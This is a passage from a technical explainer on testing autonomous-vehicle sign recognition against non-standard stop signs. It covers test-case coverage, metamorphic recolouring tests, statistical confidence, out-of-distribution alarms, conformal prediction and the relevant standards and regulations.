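Each response also needs a deadline. At 30 miles per hour, the car in the earlier braking example had to recognise a sign about 37 metres before the stopping point, so a test at that speed should count any later recognition as a failure.

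Requesting help also takes time, and the answer may be wrong, as it was when a Waymo car in Austin requested help about a school bus. Testers should therefore record what the car does after it requests help, including when nobody answers.

### Choosing the cases

The next step is to list what could affect recognition. A modest list might have five factors:

- six colour schemes: white on red, white on black, black on white, white on blue, white on green, and black on yellow
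- three outlines: octagon, circle and inverted triangle
- three wordings: STOP, no word, and an unrelated word
- five distances: 15, 25, 37, 50 and 100 metres
- four lighting conditions: bright daylight, low sun behind the sign, dusk, and night with headlights

The five factors make 6 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 1,080 cases. A computer can process that many edited photographs in minutes, but on a test track someone has to set up each case. Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Six colour schemes and five distances make 30 pairs, and each case can contain only one of them, so the set needs at least 30 cases. All the factors together make 173 pairs and each case covers ten, so 30 cases, or a few more, should be enough.

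A set this small can miss failures that occur only when three conditions are combined. For example, a detector might miss white-on-black signs only at 50 metres at dusk. Colour, distance and lighting make 120 combinations, and 30 cases can include at most 30 of them, so at least 90 go untested. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 120 cases. Adding only the cases that look most dangerous needs fewer extra cases. Testing white-on-black octagons marked STOP at every distance in every kind of light, for instance, adds at most 20.

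Driving towards a sign also saves work, because the car passes through all five distances in each approach. On a track, 216 approaches would cover all 1,080 cases. Covering only every pair of values from any two of the other four factors would take at least 24 approaches.

### Recolouring as a metamorphic test

A metamorphic test compares two answers from the same program, whereas an ordinary test compares the program's answer with one that a person has marked as correct. *MarMot* (2023) describes a metamorphic test in terms of a source case, a follow-up case made by altering the source, and a relation that should hold between the two outputs. For example, slightly brightening a photograph should leave a classifier's answer almost unchanged. In a recolouring test, the source is a photograph of a red stop sign, the follow-up is the same photograph with the sign's face made black, and the answer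 should still be "stop".

*Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) credits Chen and colleagues with proposing the method in 1998 and describes choosing the relation as the main difficulty. The right relation depends on the object. *TigAug* (2025) uses colour changes to test programs that detect traffic lights, and the program's answer should change when a light changes from red to green.

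For a stop sign, the developer has to decide how much change to tolerate. Requiring only the same label is a weak condition, because the confidence could fall sharply and still stay above the threshold. A stricter relation might also limit the fall in confidence to 0.1, or the loss of recognition distance to five metres.

Some tests of sign classifiers already include colour changes. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study on the German benchmark, includes changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and colour depth, as well as conversion to greyscale. These changes imitate different lighting or camera processing rather than a sign painted black.

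Suppose a developer tests a detector on 200 photographs of stop signs, each in red and in white on black, with these results:

| | Black version recognised | Black version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Red version recognised | 150 | 30 |
| Red version missed | 4 | 16 |

Recognition falls from 180 signs to 154, or from 90 to 77 per cent. To check whether chance could explain the drop, the developer can use McNemar's test, which considers only the signs whose result changed. If colour made no difference, losses and gains should be about equally common. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is:

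(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 4)² / (30 + 4) = 676 / 34 ≈ 19.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, and a value as high as 19.9 less than once in 100,000 tests. The detector therefore depends on colour. The size of the loss is less certain, with a best estimate of 13 percentage points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 18.

The 16 signs that the detector missed in both colours satisfy the relation because its answer stayed the same, even though that answer was wrong. *MarMot* also notes that satisfying a relation doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. A developer therefore needs the ordinary miss rate as well as the comparison.

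### Edited images, simulation, tracks and recorded drives

A developer can present an unusual sign to the software in four ways, and the cheaper ones leave out more of the real situation.

| Method | What it tests well | What it leaves out | Cost of one more case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs | The effect of colour alone | Braking, and how real paint or sheeting reflects light | Almost nothing |
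| Simulation | The whole approach, including braking | Some details of real cameras, surfaces and light | Low, once the simulator exists |
| Printed signs on a track | The real car and camera | The variety of real streets | High |
| Recorded drives | Real streets and real look-alikes | Any sign the cars never passed | Low for common signs, very high for rare ones |

Testers would naturally start with edited photographs, but an edit can change more than they intend. Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025), in *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, edited 300 photographs of undamaged signs to train models that judge when a sign needs replacing. Their colour effects ranged from mild fading through strong fading and hue shifts to complete inversion. Many edits affected more than one property, so people had to correct the labels by hand.

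Inverting a sign's colours reverses its contrast polarity as well as changing its hue, so it can't isolate the effect of hue. Inversion subtracts each colour value from 255. The earlier sample red of (180, 30, 40) becomes (75, 225, 215), a bright turquoise, and the white letters become nearly black.

The sign's material matters in track tests because real signs are retroreflective and ordinary printed paper isn't. A night test with paper signs would not show how well a system recognizes real ones. In the Mobileye tests, Nassi and colleagues avoided printing by projecting signs onto a white screen. This method works poorly for black signs, because a projector makes black by leaving the screen unlit, and a white screen in daylight is never very dark.

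The car's memory can also spoil a track test. Some of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared. If testers replaced a red sign with a black one at the same spot, the car might display the remembered red sign and appear to pass. Testers should drive the car past the spot between runs and check that the display has cleared.

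A recorded drive can't show how the car would have moved under new software. If the new software commands braking at a sign in old footage, the recorded car still continues at its original speed, so every later frame shows a view that the braking car would not have had. Simulation can show what happens after the car brakes, provided that the detector responds to simulated signs as it does to real ones. A developer can check this by photographing the printed signs on the track and comparing the detector's results on those photographs with its results on edited and simulated versions.

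It is probably cheapest to run all 1,080 cases on edited images first, then simulate the ones that look doubtful, and then test the worst few dozen on a track.

### Look-alikes and human drivers

The test set needs plenty of things that should not cause a stop, because a recogniser that labelled everything beside the road a stop sign would recognise every black octagon in the test. These could include red logos, black-on-white speed limit signs, rectangular signs marking where to stop on red, and posters and clothing that show a stop sign. Some should be black, because a recogniser that has just learned to accept black octagons could start mistaking an octagonal shop sign that it used to ignore for a stop sign.

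Recorded drives are the best source of look-alikes, because a car passes thousands of them for every black stop sign. Developers can also use the recordings to count false stops per thousand kilometres. An error rate of 1 per cent on red logos might mean one false stop a year on a country road but several a week on a street full of restaurants.

The software's miss rate should be compared with a human baseline. If most people can't identify a white-on-black stop sign at 100 metres at dusk either, the software's failure there may have more to do with the light than with its training. People should see the same frames as the software, at the same resolution and for the same length of time, to test whether the frames contain enough information to identify the sign. This test understates what drivers can do, because a person looking through a windscreen sees more detail than many cameras record.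 A second group should therefore view the signs from the car on the track.

The participants shouldn't know that the study is about stop signs, since people notice what they expect to see. Each person should also see a given sign in only one colour, because someone who has seen the red version may remember the junction. A detector can be tested on both versions if its weights stay fixed between tests and it processes each photograph separately.

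### What a clean result proves

If the finished software recognises black stop signs in all 300 of its trials, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent. Software that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass 300 independent trials in a row with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 0.05, and a higher failure rate would make passing them all even less likely.

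After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation is not valid if the 300 trials are repeated passes of the same few signs. In the extreme case described earlier, where the detector either always recognises a particular sign or never does, each pass of a sign after the first provides no new information.

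| How the 300 clean passes were made | Upper limit on the share of signs missed |
|---|---|
| 300 different signs, once each | 1.0% |
| 30 signs, ten times each | 9.5% |
| One sign, 300 times | 95% |

Repeated passes add a little information because the light and the car's path vary, so the true limits for the last two rows are below these figures. Printing more signs is still better than driving past the same ones more often. The signs should differ in ways that real ones do, such as lettering, border width, gloss and wear, because 300 copies of one design are in some respects no better a test than a single sign.

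The result also applies only to the version of the software tested. Waymo traced its first school-bus violations to a software update, so a developer should repeat the recolouring test after every update. The developer should also hide some of the test signs from the engineers who train the network. Otherwise, they may correct its answers on the test signs without improving it on others.

### Alarms for unfamiliar signs

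No test programme can include every design that a homeowners' association might choose, so the car also needs a way to detect signs unlike those in its training images. Engineers call such signs out-of-distribution. A detector gives each image an outlier score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest alarm flags a sign as unusual when the classifier's confidence in its label is low. It would miss a black-on-white stop sign that the classifier confidently labelled a speed limit sign.

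*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) adds written rules to detectors that flag unusual images. One rule is that a stop sign must be red and octagonal. Three networks separately identify each sign's class, colour and shape, and the program checks whether the three answers satisfy the rules. Each rule has a weight learned from ordinary images, and breaking a rule raises the image's outlier score by that weight. The weight for the octagonal shape of a stop sign was about 4.89.

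A black stop sign could trigger such an alarm in two ways. If the first network labels it "stop", its colour breaks the rule for stop signs. If the network labels it "speed limit", its octagonal shape breaks the rule for speed limit signs, which are round in Germany, so the mistake raises an alarm even if the network is confident. Both cases depend on the other two networks identifying the colour and shape correctly, and a network that had never seen a black octagon might get either wrong.

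Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested the alarms on German signs mixed with outliers. The middle column of the table gives the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary sign. The last column gives the share of ordinary signs that set off a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of outliers.

| Alarm | Outlier scores higher | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
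| Rules alone | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Classifier's confidence | 99.0% | 3.0% |
| Several networks combined | 99.8% | 0.9% |
| Several networks plus rules | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| The same, trained with examples of outliers | 99.95% | 0.1% |

The rules alone are useless at this setting, presumably because some outliers break none of them, so a threshold low enough to flag those outliers also flags most ordinary signs. But adding the rules to a good alarm removes more than a third of its false alarms.

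The alarms would probably work less well on a black stop sign than these figures suggest. The outliers were random noise and photographs of unrelated scenes and objects, all of which look much less like a road sign than a black octagon marked STOP does. The colour rule might partly compensate, because it targets signs with the wrong colour, but Kirchheim and Ortmeier did not test recoloured signs.

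When the alarm flags an unusual sign, slowing down and looking again is safer than discarding the sign. An alarm that discarded unusual signs would, like the colour extractor described earlier, also reject black stop signs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Some recognisers can label a sign "unknown". *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a few examples from a system that recognises 41 kinds of sign and runs on hardware small enough for a car. It labelled a large blue direction board, a type missing from its training images, "unknown" with a confidence of 0.91. It labelled another unfamiliar direction sign "direction", with a confidence of only 0.50. These few examples don't show how often the system labels unfamiliar signs "unknown".

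### Estimating the chance of error

An alarm only distinguishes usual inputs from unusual ones. An estimate of the probability that an answer is wrong would let the software make finer choices between stopping, slowing and carrying on.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues studied uncertainty estimates using sequences of ten images taken as a car approached a German sign. They added realistic rain, darkness, dirt, blur and other interference. Their network misclassified 7.89 per cent of the images when it classified each one separately. Using the most common classification so far in each sequence reduced the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image.

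They then compared ways of estimating the chance that the combined answer was wrong. The simplest multiplies the error probabilities of the separate images, as in the earlier ten-frame example. Its estimates were far too low, because errors in successive images are not independent.

The researchers' own method uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about factors such as image quality and how many of the sign classifier's answers so far agree. It showed no measurable overconfidence. In 65.9 per cent of cases it could put the chance of error at no more than 0.72 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

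The method could still fail on a black stop sign. If the network labelled the sign a speed limit in all ten images, the answers would agree, and the method would probably report a very low chance of error. Its guarantees apply only to images like those used to calibrate it, and Groß and colleagues kept all their images within the intended conditions of use. They propose a separate check for whether a car has left those conditions, using, for instance, its position from satellite navigation. A developer could use such a check to flag private estates known to have non-standard signs.

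Conformal prediction produces a list of possible labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the list contains the right label. The developer first runs the classifier on, say, 999 labelled signs that it was not trained on, and gives each sign a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. For a 95 per cent guarantee, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. For each new sign, the program lists every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

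In the earlier softmax example, a black-on-white stop sign had probabilities of 0.26 for "stop", 0.71 for "speed limit" and 0.04 for "yield", which give scores of 0.74, 0.29 and 0.96. With a cut-off of 0.80, the list contains both "stop" and "speed limit", which is good reason for the car to slow down. With a cut-off of 0.50, the list contains only "speed limit".

The guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) explains. Roughly, the new sign must be like another random draw from the same collection. If every stop sign in the calibration set is red, a black one doesn't meet that condition. Adding a few black ones would not be enough, because the 95 per cent is an average over all signs. The program could leave "stop" off the list for every black stop sign and still reach 95 per cent overall. To get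 a guarantee for black stop signs, the developer would have to calibrate on a separate set of them.

### What standards and regulations require

None of the main standards and regulations appears to require developers to test their systems on stop signs in unusual colours. Most of them regulate how a developer looks for dangers but let the developer choose which dangers to consider.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by shortcomings in a design rather than by faults, such as a working camera missing a black stop sign. It calls for developers to search for conditions that trigger such failures. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Both standards are mainly about process, so they would be unlikely to require tests of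 particular sign colours. An assessor could still ask why a company whose cars enter private estates had never tested a black sign.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, can't make any test compulsory, because carmakers may sell a car without a good rating. In sign recognition, its protocols have mainly rewarded systems that inform drivers of the speed limit.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) contains the most specific test of sign recognition. It covers intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or holds the car's speed down. It doesn't apply to stop signs, and it excludes unusual speed limit signs by requiring that test signs meet the national standard for design and size and have no fading or damage that materially changes how they look.

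The testers choose at least three signs that show the new speed limit as a number and three that change the limit without stating the new one, such as the sign that ends a restriction. The car must determine the right limit no later than two seconds after passing each sign. That would be too late for a stop sign, which the car has to recognise well before reaching it. On a separate drive, normally of 400 kilometres, the car must have the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance.

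The regulation requires the car's map to omit the positions of the numbered signs at the start of the test, so the car can't pass by looking them up. This requirement would be worth copying in a test of black stop signs.

The newest rules are the UN's regulations on automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they are the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. One, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of its treaty's parties object within six months, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. The other is a global technical regulation under a second treaty. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country that has signed that treaty, including the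 United States, decides how much of the regulation to bring into national law.

Neither text sets out a fixed list of signs to test. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The technical regulation requires simulation, track tests and real-world driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but the manufacturer's analysis largely determines what those tests cover.

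The manufacturer must also describe where and when the system will operate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, lists geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting among the details to specify. A company could therefore exclude gated estates and never test its system on black stop signs. If it included gated estates but skipped that test, its safety case would have a clear gap.

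China has presented a more prescriptive method for checking whether automated cars obey traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, which testers check in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads. A list that long could easily include a non-standard stop sign.

Software requirements are less strict for cars with a human driver. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, accepts that such a system may not recognise certain conditions and keeps the driver responsible for control.

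The new UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their automated cars in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. This could reveal a weakness that testing didn't find, but it probably won't reveal failures to stop on empty streets unless manufacturers look for them.
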